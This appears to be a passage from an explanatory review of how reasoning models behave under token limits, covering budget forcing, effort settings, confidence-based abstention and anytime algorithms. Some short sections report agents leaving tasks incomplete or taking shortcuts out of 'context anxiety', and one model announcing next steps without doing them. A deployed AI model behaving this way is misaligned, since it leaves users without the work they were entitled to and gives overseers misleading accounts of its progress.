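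The researchers run the same question twice, once with the control and once without, and stop both runs after the same number of tokens, B. A run that has already finished keeps its own answer. For an unfinished run, they close the reasoning and take the option letter that the model rates most probable as its next token as the forced answer. This prevents leakage. To check the method, they also applied it to finished traces, where it matched the model's own answer in at least 98.3% of cases.

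In the same study, forced answers also depended on what the trace contained. Replacing a question's unfinished trace with equally long reasoning about another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Random tokens lowered it less.

At any stopping point, each pair of runs falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the two has finished. The overall effect of a control is then a sum over the groups:

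accuracy difference = Σ (share of pairs in group) × (accuracy difference within group)

This extends the earlier equation for finished and cut runs to compare two ways of running a model. If a control works only by making the model finish sooner, the gain will come from pairs in which one run has finished and the other hasn't. If it also makes the reasoning more efficient, pairs in which neither run has finished should also show a gain.

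### Announcing a token limit

The first control was a prompt that gave Qwen3-14B a reasoning-token limit, asked for a strategy to suit it and told the model to answer once it had enough evidence. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and a 500-question sample of MMLU-Pro. The prompt shortened typical traces by 12–17%, but their length barely depended on the stated limit. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of runs with the smallest stated limit stayed within it.

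Accuracy at the same stopping point hardly changed, with differences of −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro. Only the +2.0 difference was clearly above zero.

A larger experiment on the MMLU-Pro questions, with eight runs per question for each instruction, helps to explain why. Some of its results at a stop of 512 tokens were:

| Instruction before the run | Median full trace (tokens) | Finished by 512 | Accuracy at 512 |
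|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Budget prompt, limit of 512 | 900 | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Budget prompt, limit of 2,048 | 921 | 23.5% | 60.5% |
| Budget prompt with no number | 874 | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| An irrelevant number, 512 | 1,020 | 21.2% | 60.0% |
| Be concise and answer early | 679 | 36.4% | 63.5% |

The budget prompt shortened reasoning just as much without a number as with one, so the wording about a limited budget seems to make the model briefer. Announcing the limit the researchers enforced was no better than announcing a wrong one.

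Carlon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the announced budget from Qwen3-14B's internal activity. At the end of the prompt, the classifiers identified with over 90% accuracy which of four budgets the model had received. Once the reasoning had begun, they mostly did no better than chance, which suggests that little trace of the budget remained in that activity.

Telling the model how much budget remained didn't reliably help it recover from mistakes either. The researchers took runs that had ended in a wrong answer and cut them partway through. When the model was forced to answer immediately, it was right in 20–30% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the cut. With a long continuation, this rose to between 26.5% and 38.2%, but many runs came back to the same wrong answer. Stating the remaining budget made no consistent difference.

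### Asking for an early usable answer

The most effective instruction in the experiment told the model to reason very concisely and make a usable answer its priority. It contained no number. At 512 tokens, it raised accuracy by 3.8 points, which breaks down as follows:

| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Difference within group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finished | 61.9% | +4.0 | +2.5 |
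| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| Both finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

About two-thirds of the gain came from pairs in which neither run had finished. Part of that could be a direct effect of the instruction, because it was still in the prompt when the researchers read off the answer. When they removed it before reading off the answer and compared only the reasoning written so far, the difference among unfinished pairs was 2.7 points. The instruction therefore seems to have put useful reasoning earlier in the trace, as well as making more runs finish.

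The advantage had mostly disappeared by 2,048 tokens, when nearly three-quarters of the ordinary runs had finished. The gain there was 1.0 point, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 2.2 points when the researchers had the model write out its answer rather than reading the probabilities themselves, so a small benefit may remain.

This result is compatible with the panic that Wu and colleagues observed. Their request interrupted a trace that the model had begun without pressure, and it hurt performance mainly on competition mathematics and programming. The instruction to be concise applied from the first token and was tested on multiple-choice questions. No experiment has compared the two kinds of request on the same model and tasks, but the results are a reason to ask for speed at the start if the deadline is known.

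### Why low effort wins at a short deadline

The other control was the effort setting that gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b learned in training. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut the high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower-effort answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. The gap was wider on open-ended mathematics problems, where a model can't guess among options. With one run per setting, gpt-oss-120b got 61.2% right at low effort and 19.2% at high effort when cut at the same length.

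This comparison favors lower effort because the lower-effort run determines when both runs must stop. Stopping both at 512 tokens is fairer, and reduces the advantage to between 2.8 and 19.0 points. The largest gap, 19.0 points, was between low and high effort for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond. In 74% of those pairs, only the low-effort run had finished, and these pairs contributed 15.8 of the 19.0 points. Across all eight comparisons, the pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and in no comparison was the accuracy difference within these pairs clearly different from zero.

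Low effort therefore performs better at a cutoff mainly because the model already has an answer. Its unfinished reasoning is not reliably better than that from high effort, and high effort can produce better results if the model has time to finish. For a developer with a firm deadline, this supports choosing a lower effort setting over cutting off a high-effort run, as the results for GPT-6 Luna also suggested.

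Instructions to be brief may have less effect on the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that in the company's tests at medium effort or above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly, without deliberating, didn't stop it from thinking. It recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

### Wrong early answers can look certain

Lower effort had one clear disadvantage in these experiments. When the finished low- and medium-effort runs were wrong, they often put almost all their probability on the wrong option. In 21% to 36% of all their answers, the correct option got less than one chance in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% for high-effort runs cut off at the same length.

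The two standard ways of scoring probabilities treat such answers very differently. If q is the probability the model gives to the correct option, then

log loss = −ln q

Lower log loss is better. An answer that gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 has a log loss of about 1.4, and one that gives it 0.0001 has a log loss of about 9.2. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good answers. The unfinished high-effort runs had lower log loss in all eight comparisons, even though fewer of them were right. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities and can't exceed 2, so confident mistakes count for less. Lower-effort runs had better Brier scores in seven of the eight comparisons.

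Unfinished runs showed much lower confidence. When a high-effort run of gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond was cut at the low-effort length, it typically gave the correct option a probability of about 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. A harness that rejected answers below some probability would catch many of these unfinished runs, but it would let through wrong answers that finished runs gave with high probability. A natural stop is a good sign on average, as the GSM8K results showed, but a high probability adds less assurance than it seems to.

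### Hurrying because the context window looks full

An agent can also hurry when nobody has asked it to. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in Devin, the company's coding agent. When the model judged that it was nearing the end of its context window, it summarized its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even though it had plenty of room. Developers have nicknamed this behavior "context anxiety". The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

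An instruction at the start of the conversation wasn't enough to prevent the model from taking shortcuts, so Cognition repeated it at the end of the prompt. The shortcuts stopped when the company switched on the model's million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, which left no more usable space than before. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the apparent limit rather than the amount of text, although Cognition published no figures.

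The model wrote itself more notes when its context window was shorter, and it occasionally spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. The notes weren't a reliable substitute for Devin's own memory system, because they sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details.

Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 could wrap up early on long coding tasks. Compacting the context didn't stop this, since the same agent carried on. The engineers had to clear the context window completely and start a new agent, which read a handover file with the state of the work and the next steps. This kept the agent on task, but it made each run slower and more complicated, and it used more tokens.

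Later models seem to do this much less. According to the same account, Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and the engineers could drop the resets and run the whole build in one session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further and says that the behavior was gone in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither source reports how often either model showed the behavior, and both come from Anthropic, which makes the models. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its platforms.

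The problem may not have disappeared entirely. Guidance for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, reproduced on the site jc-aiwiki, advises developers not to show the model an explicit count of its remaining tokens. If the harness has to show one, the guidance recommends adding that ample context remains and that the model shouldn't stop, summarize or suggest a new session because of the count. This advice suggests that the model sometimes reacts to the number. The guidance also warns that, deep in a long session, Fable 5 occasionally ends its turn by saying what it will do next without doing it.

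This advice conflicts with Anthropic's task budgets, which deliberately show a model a countdown, unless the countdown appears only when the limit is real. An agent that is about to run out of budget needs to wrap up. An agent whose harness will compact the history and let it continue does not, but a countdown encourages it to wrap up anyway.

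## When should an answer from unfinished reasoning be withheld?

An answer is worth submitting if its chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk of a mistake. If a mistake does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, that chance has to exceed two-thirds. The chance is hard to estimate because a model's confidence is only loosely related to its accuracy and can change with the budget.

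### What forcing gains and what it costs

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, counted right, wrong and withheld answers separately. They gave Qwen3-8B about 4,000 tokens for each of 500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers from the DAPO collection. When the model ran until the cap, it submitted right answers to 7.6% of the problems and wrong answers to 0.4%. When the researchers ended its reasoning halfway through the budget, leaving the other half for an explanation and an answer, right submissions rose to 28.6% and wrong ones to 10.6%. The other 61% still ended without a valid answer, since the model could run out of tokens while writing its explanation.

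Whether this is an improvement depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer be worth 1, a withheld one 0 and a wrong one −c. If R and W are the shares of problems with right and wrong submissions, then

average value per problem = R − c × W

Forcing added 21.0 points to R and 10.2 to W, so it pays only if 10.2 × c is less than 21.0, which means c below about 2.1. The same calculation gives very different limits for the study's other tests, which include Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and LiveCodeBench:

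| Model, test and token cap | Extra right | Extra wrong | Forcing pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO, 4,000 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO, 8,000 | 17.8 | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 13.3 | 26.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench, 4,000 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DAPO, 4,000 | 20.4 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
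| Qwen3.5-4B, Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

On Omni-MATH, forcing the 8-billion-parameter model did harm even if a mistake cost no more than a right answer earned. The smaller model rarely completed an answer under forcing, but the answers it did complete were mostly right, so forcing it made sense even when mistakes were expensive. (Its last figure is rough, because one point on Omni-MATH is only three problems.)

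### The break-even chance for one answer

These limits apply to a harness that submits every forced answer. A harness that can estimate the chance p that a particular answer is right can do better by deciding case by case. Submitting is worth p − c × (1 − p) on average and withholding is worth 0, so the harness should submit only if

p > c / (1 + c)

This gives a threshold of 50% when c is 1, 75% when c is 3 and about 95% when c is 20. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule, telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

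In the school bus example, suppose a correct booking saves the office $100 of staff time and a missing bus costs $300 to replace on the morning of the trip. Then c is 3, and the office should use a forced answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With c at 3, forcing every answer on DAPO at 4,000 tokens would score −3.2 points, compared with +6.4 for letting the model run out of tokens. Some of the forced answers would be more than 75% likely to be right, and submitting only those would score higher than either policy.

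Withholding an answer can also do harm, for instance if the school loses its chance to book any buses. If a withheld answer is worth −w, the threshold falls to (c − w)/(1 + c). With c at 3 and w at 2, a 25% chance of being right is enough.

### Confidence thresholds with budget forcing

In selective question answering, a system may decline to answer any question. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, combined this with budget forcing, running s1 and an open 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on the thirty AIME 2024 problems at budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and withheld answers below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

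With no threshold, accuracy rose with the budget. With a threshold of 0.95, the system answered only a few questions on small budgets, but very accurately. On larger budgets, a smaller share of its answers were right, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the extra reasoning did harm, because the system was also answering more questions. The DeepSeek model's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, even as it found more of them.

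Jurayj and colleagues scored the results with c, the penalty for a wrong answer, set to 0, 1 and 20. When c is 0, as in most benchmarks, withholding can't help, and the two models looked about equally good. When c was 1, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores compared with answering everything, and the DeepSeek model was well ahead of s1 at larger budgets.

If the confidence figures had been calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, the best threshold for c = 1 would have been 0.5. The researchers don't claim that 0.95 was optimal, and thirty problems are too few to tell. *SVR* (2026), which trains a model to check and revise its own answers over up to ten rounds, reports that raising the confidence threshold didn't necessarily reduce stops on wrong answers or improve accuracy. It is safer to choose the threshold by using problems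 with known answers.

### Scoring an answer by its most surprising tokens

Chen and Li's method, Tail-CRC, does this. Its score only has to tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it needn't work as a probability. The score is based on the surprise of each token, which is the log loss described earlier, applied to the token the model wrote. Surprise is about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. The harness looks at the text the model writes after its reasoning closes, including the explanation, and computes the score S as the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens. For an explanation of 200 tokens, S is the average of the 20 highest surprises. This takes only one run, but the model's provider has to return token probabilities.

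Scoring only the final answer, as Jurayj and colleagues did, works less well when answers vary in form. The explanation has usually settled the final number before the model writes it, so even a wrong number can look almost certain. In one example, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong whole number with a surprise of less than one millionth, and the rule based on the final answer accepted it. The same rule rejected a correct answer, −(2 + √3), because the expression can be written in several ways and the model was less sure of its exact form. The score from the explanation rejected the wrong answer and accepted the correct one.

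The researchers compared scores by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance. On Omni-MATH at 4,000 tokens, the figure was 75.6% for a score based on the most surprising tokens of the explanation and 62.8% for one based on the final answer alone. Adding up the surprise of every token could do worse than chance, because longer explanations get higher totals. For Qwen3.5-4B on DAPO, the total was higher for the wrong answer in only 11% of pairs.

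A plain average over the explanation did about as well as the top 10%, with each better in 18 of 36 comparisons. However, the top 10% was consistently better on long DAPO explanations at 8,000 tokens. Most of the improvement therefore comes from looking at the explanation and correcting for its length.

### Setting the cutoff on labeled problems

The cutoff comes from a set of problems with known answers, which the researchers call the calibration set:

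1. The developer fixes the model, its settings and the scoring rule, then runs the model once on each of n calibration problems.
2. The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable share of all problems that end in a wrong submission, and calculates j = (n + 1) × α, rounded down.
3. The cutoff is the jth lowest score among the wrong calibration answers. If there are fewer than j wrong answers, every valid answer may pass.
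4. On a new problem, the harness submits the answer if it is valid and its score is below the cutoff.

With 300 problems and α = 6.5%, j is 19, because 301 × 0.065 is about 19.6, which is rounded down. The cutoff is the nineteenth-lowest wrong score, so eighteen of the wrong calibration answers would have passed. The 1 in n + 1 stands for the next problem, which is equally likely to fall at any position among the 301. The expected rate of wrong submissions is therefore at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

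Chen and Li estimate that running 300 problems through the 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.73. Trustworthy answers to check against may cost much more, especially for open-ended work. To change α later, the developer only has to recalculate the cutoff.

### What the guarantee covers

The bound holds for a model of any accuracy, but it assumes the calibration and future problems are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same source in no special order. The developer also has to choose the model and the score without looking at the calibration results, and the calibration labels have to be right.

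The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets and future problems, so the wrong-submission rate for a particular calibration set can exceed α. In the study's tests, the rate stayed within the bound for 28 of 36 combinations of model, cap and target. When the researchers repeatedly split the Omni-MATH problems into different calibration and test sets, the rate for Qwen3-8B at 4,000 tokens averaged 6.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

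The bound also covers wrong submissions as a share of all problems, including those on which the harness submits nothing, so the share of submitted answers that are wrong can be much higher. On Omni-MATH at 4,000 tokens, the trained version of Qwen3-8B, after filtering, gave wrong answers to 5.8% of problems, within the 6.5% target. But it submitted answers to only 22.5% of problems, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong.

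A constructed example in the study's appendix shows how one of the two rates can change while the other stays the same. Suppose that each answer's chance of being right is known and that these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A harness that submits only answers above 80% will submit 20% of them. A tenth of those are wrong, so 2% of all problems end in a wrong submission. If the problems become easier and the chances are spread from 50% to 100%, the same rule submits 40% of answers. A tenth of these are still wrong, but the share of all problems with a wrong submission doubles to 4%. This is not a problem for a user who knows c, because every submitted answer is still above the same threshold, but the rule no longer meets the 2% rate that an operator may have promised.

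The promised rate can also fail to hold when the type of problem changes. When the researchers applied the DAPO cutoffs to Omni-MATH, the trained Qwen3.5-4B model submitted every valid answer, and its wrong-submission rate was 9.8% at 4,000 tokens and 12.8% at 8,000.

A different statistical test, Learn-then-Test, can limit the error rate among submitted answers, but it needs far more evidence. A developer choosing among ten cutoffs needs at least 44 accepted calibration answers, all correct, to certify with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. On Omni-MATH, Chen and Li certified an error limit in only 3 of 72 attempts, and the limit was 30% each time.

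### Results on mathematics and code

Before filtering, the researchers trained the models to work within the cap. They used reinforcement learning with forced answers on 400 DAPO problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The table shows the percentages of all problems that Qwen3-8B answered right (before the slash) and wrong (after it). The filter's target was 6.5%.

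| Test and token cap | Left to run | Forced | Trained and forced | Trained, forced and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 | 7.6 / 0.4 | 28.6 / 10.6 | 41.4 / 18.9 | 33.9 / 7.1 |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 53.2 / 14.6 | 57.5 / 26.4 | 39.1 / 5.9 |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 10.0 / 1.7 | 22.7 / 18.7 | 29.3 / 30.3 | 16.7 / 5.8 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 17.7 / 5.0 | 31.0 / 31.3 | 38.8 / 41.8 | 18.0 / 6.5 |
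| LiveCodeBench, 4,000 | 27.7 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 9.3 | 49.2 / 8.3 | 48.5 / 7.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, 8,000 | not run | 58.3 / 11.3 | 62.8 / 11.8 | 54.7 / 4.8 |

Training produced more right answers on every test, including code, although the model was trained only on mathematics. On mathematics, it also produced many more wrong answers. The filter removed most of these but also rejected many right answers. On Omni-MATH at 8,000 tokens, it cut wrong submissions from 41.8% to 6.5% and right ones from 38.8% to 18.0%. By the same arithmetic as before, filtering is worthwhile once c exceeds about 0.5 to 0.9 on the mathematics tests and about 1.2 on code at 8,000 tokens.

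The untrained model left to run (the first column) is more competitive than it looks. At 8,000 tokens, it submitted right answers to 35.4% of the DAPO problems and wrong ones to only 0.8%, which again shows how reliable answers can be when the model stops on its own. If c is 1, it scores 34.6 points, slightly more than the 33.2 for the trained and filtered model. If c is 3, its lead grows to nearly 12 points. A stricter filter would probably narrow the gap, but a developer with a fairly high token limit and a heavy penalty for wrong answers may do best by discarding every run that doesn't finish. At 4,000 tokens, where few runs finish, the trained and filtered model was better on all three tests when c was 1.

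The DAPO results need some caution because Chen and Li first tried a score based on the final answer alone. With that score, the 8-billion-parameter model missed the criteria they had set in advance, so they switched to a score based on the explanation and reanalyzed the same DAPO runs. The Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench tests used new problems, and the researchers fixed their cutoffs before seeing the test labels. The study covers two fairly small models.

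The filter acts only after the model has spent its tokens, but other methods give up sooner. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly estimates whether continuing is worthwhile while the model is reasoning. At every withholding rate tested, the remaining answers were more accurate than when the decision was made at the start or at one fixed point. On average, the method gave up in the first half of the run. *BARS* (2026) draws several answers in sequence and either answers, stops early or refuses, given a fixed budget and target error.

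### How penalties for wrong answers can backfire in training

Chen and Li show that penalizing wrong answers during training, which seems natural when such answers are harmful, can encourage a model not to answer at all under a hard token cap. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for running out of tokens. A weak model that usually answers incorrectly can then improve its average reward by never finishing.

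In the type of reinforcement learning they used, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. On a hard problem, for example, five of eight attempts might be wrong and the other three cut off. With λ = 1, each wrong attempt gets −1 and each cut-off attempt gets 0, so the average reward is −0.625. The cut-off attempts are 0.625 above the average and the wrong ones 0.375 below it, so training makes the model more likely to run out of budget, even though no attempt contains a correct solution. With no penalty, all eight attempts get 0 and the group has no effect on training.

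More generally, running out beats the average whenever

R / (R + W) < λ / (1 + λ)

where R and W are now the chances of a right and a wrong answer on that problem. This is the earlier break-even rule in a different setting. With λ = 1, running out is the better choice on any problem where fewer than half of the model's submitted answers are right. With λ = 0.25, the figure is 20%. For a harness, withholding such answers is sensible. For a model in training, it also removes the attempts from which the model could have learned to do better.

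The researchers describe this race with two equations. Let a be the probability that the model attempts an answer, q the probability that an attempt is right, and κ how fast the model's solving improves relative to its willingness to try. Then

da/dt = a(1 − a)[(1 + λ)q − λ]

dq/dt = κ(1 + λ)aq(1 − q)

While q is below break-even, the model attempts fewer and fewer problems, which slows the improvement in q. With λ = 1, κ = 0.5 and a starting success rate of 20%, the model recovers only if it initially attempts more than 36% of problems. If it initially attempts 50%, both a and q eventually reach 1, but if it initially attempts 25%, attempts die out and the success rate levels off at about 31%. Without a penalty, the model always recovers.

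These equations describe an idealized learner, and Chen and Li didn't fit them to their training runs. Their appendix also gives another standard learning rule under which right answers always become more common, and do so faster with a penalty. The experiments are therefore the better evidence. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on DAPO at 4,000 tokens:

| Reward for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Cut off | Right minus wrong, after filtering |
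|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% | 26.8 |
| −0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 21.8 |
| −1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% | 19.6 |
| −1, with an option to abstain | 33.4% | 18.2% | 44.8% | 21.2 |

In every row, the penalties reduced right answers by more than wrong ones. The difference was largest when the model could abstain, which it did on only 0.6% of the problems. In that case, right answers fell by 8.0 points and wrong ones barely changed. With the full penalty and no option to abstain, the cap cut off 65% of training attempts in the first ten updates and 63% in the last ten. In one of the runs without a penalty, that share fell from 64% to 47%. So the penalized model didn't stop trying, which is the worst case in the equations, but it also didn't learn to finish in time.

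On Omni-MATH at 8,000 tokens, however, the model trained with the full penalty kept 4.0 points more right answers after filtering than the model trained without a penalty. Each penalty was tested with only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Another disadvantage of a fixed penalty is that it builds a single value of c into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to read a confidence target in the prompt and answer or abstain accordingly, so users can set different targets. A separate cutoff also lets users do this, without retraining the model.

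### Does confidence mean the same thing at every budget?

Chen and Li fitted a separate cutoff for each token cap. A developer who wants to use one cutoff for every cap needs to know whether calibration changes with the amount of reasoning, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) make the most direct claim, arguing in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that reasoning beyond some point makes models overconfident. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Then they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

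| Instruction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 |

These results don't support the claim. Calibration error was lowest with the most reasoning, and the model was most overconfident with none. The error did rise between no reasoning and light reasoning, but the theory predicts a fall followed by a rise. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that their curve doesn't have that shape.

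The last two columns are also inconsistent. Calibration error averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, so it can't be smaller than the gap between overall average confidence and accuracy. A model that is 24.5 points too confident overall must have a calibration error of at least 0.245, but the table gives 0.015. Every row has the same problem. Unless the two columns come from different sets of responses, at least one of them is wrong.

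Even with correct figures, the design couldn't show the effect of a token budget, because the "budgets" were only instructions. Such instructions control length poorly, as Carlon and colleagues also found. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on GSM8K when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. In the Llama study, only 42% of responses were usable, and the researchers warn that the model may have been more likely to give a usable response when it was confident. They tested the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model only without reasoning.

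*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) provides better-controlled evidence of overconfidence. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports and asked it to predict how confident the experts had been in each, from low to very high. As they raised the model's thinking budget, it increasingly overstated the experts' confidence. However, this measures how well the model judges other people's certainty, which may not match how well it judges its own answers.

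*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined models' confidence in their own answers. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning, moving from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Because all these answers were wrong, the increase means the models became more confident in their mistakes. Their confidence in right answers may also have risen, as it did in Jurayj and colleagues' study, and a confidence filter can still work if confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones.

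*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the stated confidence of models with about 32 billion parameters became better calibrated as they reasoned. Prolonging the reasoning with budget forcing didn't reliably improve calibration further, which suggests that the usefulness of the reasoning matters more than its length.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared several measures in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made confidence based on token probabilities less accurate, in one case raising calibration error from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement between repeated answers became a better guide in all sixteen comparisons. Generating repeated answers uses more of the budget, though, and a harness that has just run out of budget may have only one answer.

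Runs cut off by a limit may also need their own threshold. The token probabilities that Carlon and colleagues recorded indicated low confidence in unfinished runs and often high confidence in finished wrong answers. A threshold chosen on finished runs could therefore reject too many forced answers, so the calibration problems should include runs cut off at the same limit the harness will enforce.

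## When is it safe to stop reasoning early?

It is safe to stop early when the current answer is at least as likely to be right as the one the model would reach by continuing. Small open models often reach this point long before they would stop on their own, so stopping there could save many tokens. But the point is hard to recognize, and simple stopping rules often cut off reasoning that would have corrected a mistake.

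### Models often have their answer early

In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) examined 480 reasoning traces that Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small open model, wrote for AIME 2024. Wherever the model wrote "Wait", they made it give a trial answer and measured its confidence in that answer from the token probabilities. After confidence first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and in many traces more than 10,000. Continuing improved accuracy most when confidence was low and very little when it was high.

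Models sometimes also reach a correct answer, then keep reasoning and change it to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. They distinguish it from verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning but doesn't change its correct answer. They forced an answer after every line of reasoning, mostly in models that answer questions about images. In one brick-counting question, a model reached the correct count of 6, then mistakenly decided that two bricks were missing on the right and changed its answer to 5. A second model classified the errors in 4,842 such traces, attributing most to misreading the image or faulty logic and few to arithmetic.

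The most extreme way to stop early is to skip reasoning entirely. Ma and colleagues filled the thinking section of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a single statement that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its written solution. With about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned first. This fits the results for models with reasoning switched off under a fixed token cap. By about 3,500 tokens, reasoning first was better for a single attempt.

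Without a token cap, skipping the reasoning box matched full reasoning on two theorem-proving benchmarks and used less than a third of the tokens. On the other tasks, skipping it was less accurate on a single attempt, but the gap closed when the model had many attempts and only one had to succeed. The saved tokens can therefore be used to run several short attempts in parallel, if there is a way to pick out the right one. On theorem proving, where software checks each proof, running short attempts in parallel beat ordinary reasoning in a seventh of the time.

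How much accuracy a model loses by skipping reasoning depends on the task. In Caldarella and colleagues' tests, skipping it lowered the accuracy of five image models by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on questions about diagrams. But Qwen3 lost almost 19 points on GPQA.

### Anytime algorithms

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyzes an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the objects arrive irregularly and the time available varies. For such tasks they proposed the interruptible methods mentioned earlier, which they named anytime algorithms. They added that the system should be able to suspend and resume the work with almost no overhead.

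A performance profile plots answer quality against computation time. In the "one-shot" profile, the answer is worth nothing until a fixed time and doesn't improve afterwards. A reasoning model has nearly this profile if its harness returns nothing at the limit. Budget forcing makes the model more like an anytime algorithm, and Wu and colleagues' interruption experiments suggest that it often comes close. However, Dean and Boddy's main analysis assumes that extra time never makes an answer worse, which isn't always true of language models.

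They also worked out how to divide time among several objects. If more time on each object brings diminishing returns, the robot should always work on the one whose answer is improving fastest. By the same principle, a token budget shared between questions should favor those on which the model is still making progress over those where it is rechecking a settled answer.

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems that combine several anytime algorithms, for problems where finding the best possible answer is impractical or not worth the cost. Researchers distinguish interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped without warning, from contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance and may produce nothing useful if stopped sooner. An effort setting is a loose kind of contract. Stopping a high-effort run at a low-effort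 length breaks that contract, and the result is worse than that of a run planned to be short.

Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling its budget each time, makes it interruptible. Suppose a harness runs a model for 1,000 tokens, then starts again with 2,000, then 4,000. These runs finish after totals of 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. If the deadline comes just before 7,000, the harness still has the answer from the 2,000-token run. However long this continues, the last finished run had more than a quarter of all the tokens used so far. This guarantee requires the model to plan for the budget it is given, and the experiments with announced token limits suggest that current models do this poorly.

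### The value of one more step

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general rule for when to stop thinking in 1991. *Learning to select computations* defines their central quantity, the value of computation, for a step c and a current state of belief b. *Learning to select computations* (2017) puts it in words that amount to

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of the computation

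where both terms cover step c and the best possible continuation after it. When no step has a positive value, the system should stop and act.

A rule that values each sentence only by its immediate effect on the answer could stop too early. In the school bus example, the model has just written "$900" and will next write that ten pupils are left over. That sentence alone may not change the figure, but it leads to the correction, so the rule could stop at $900.

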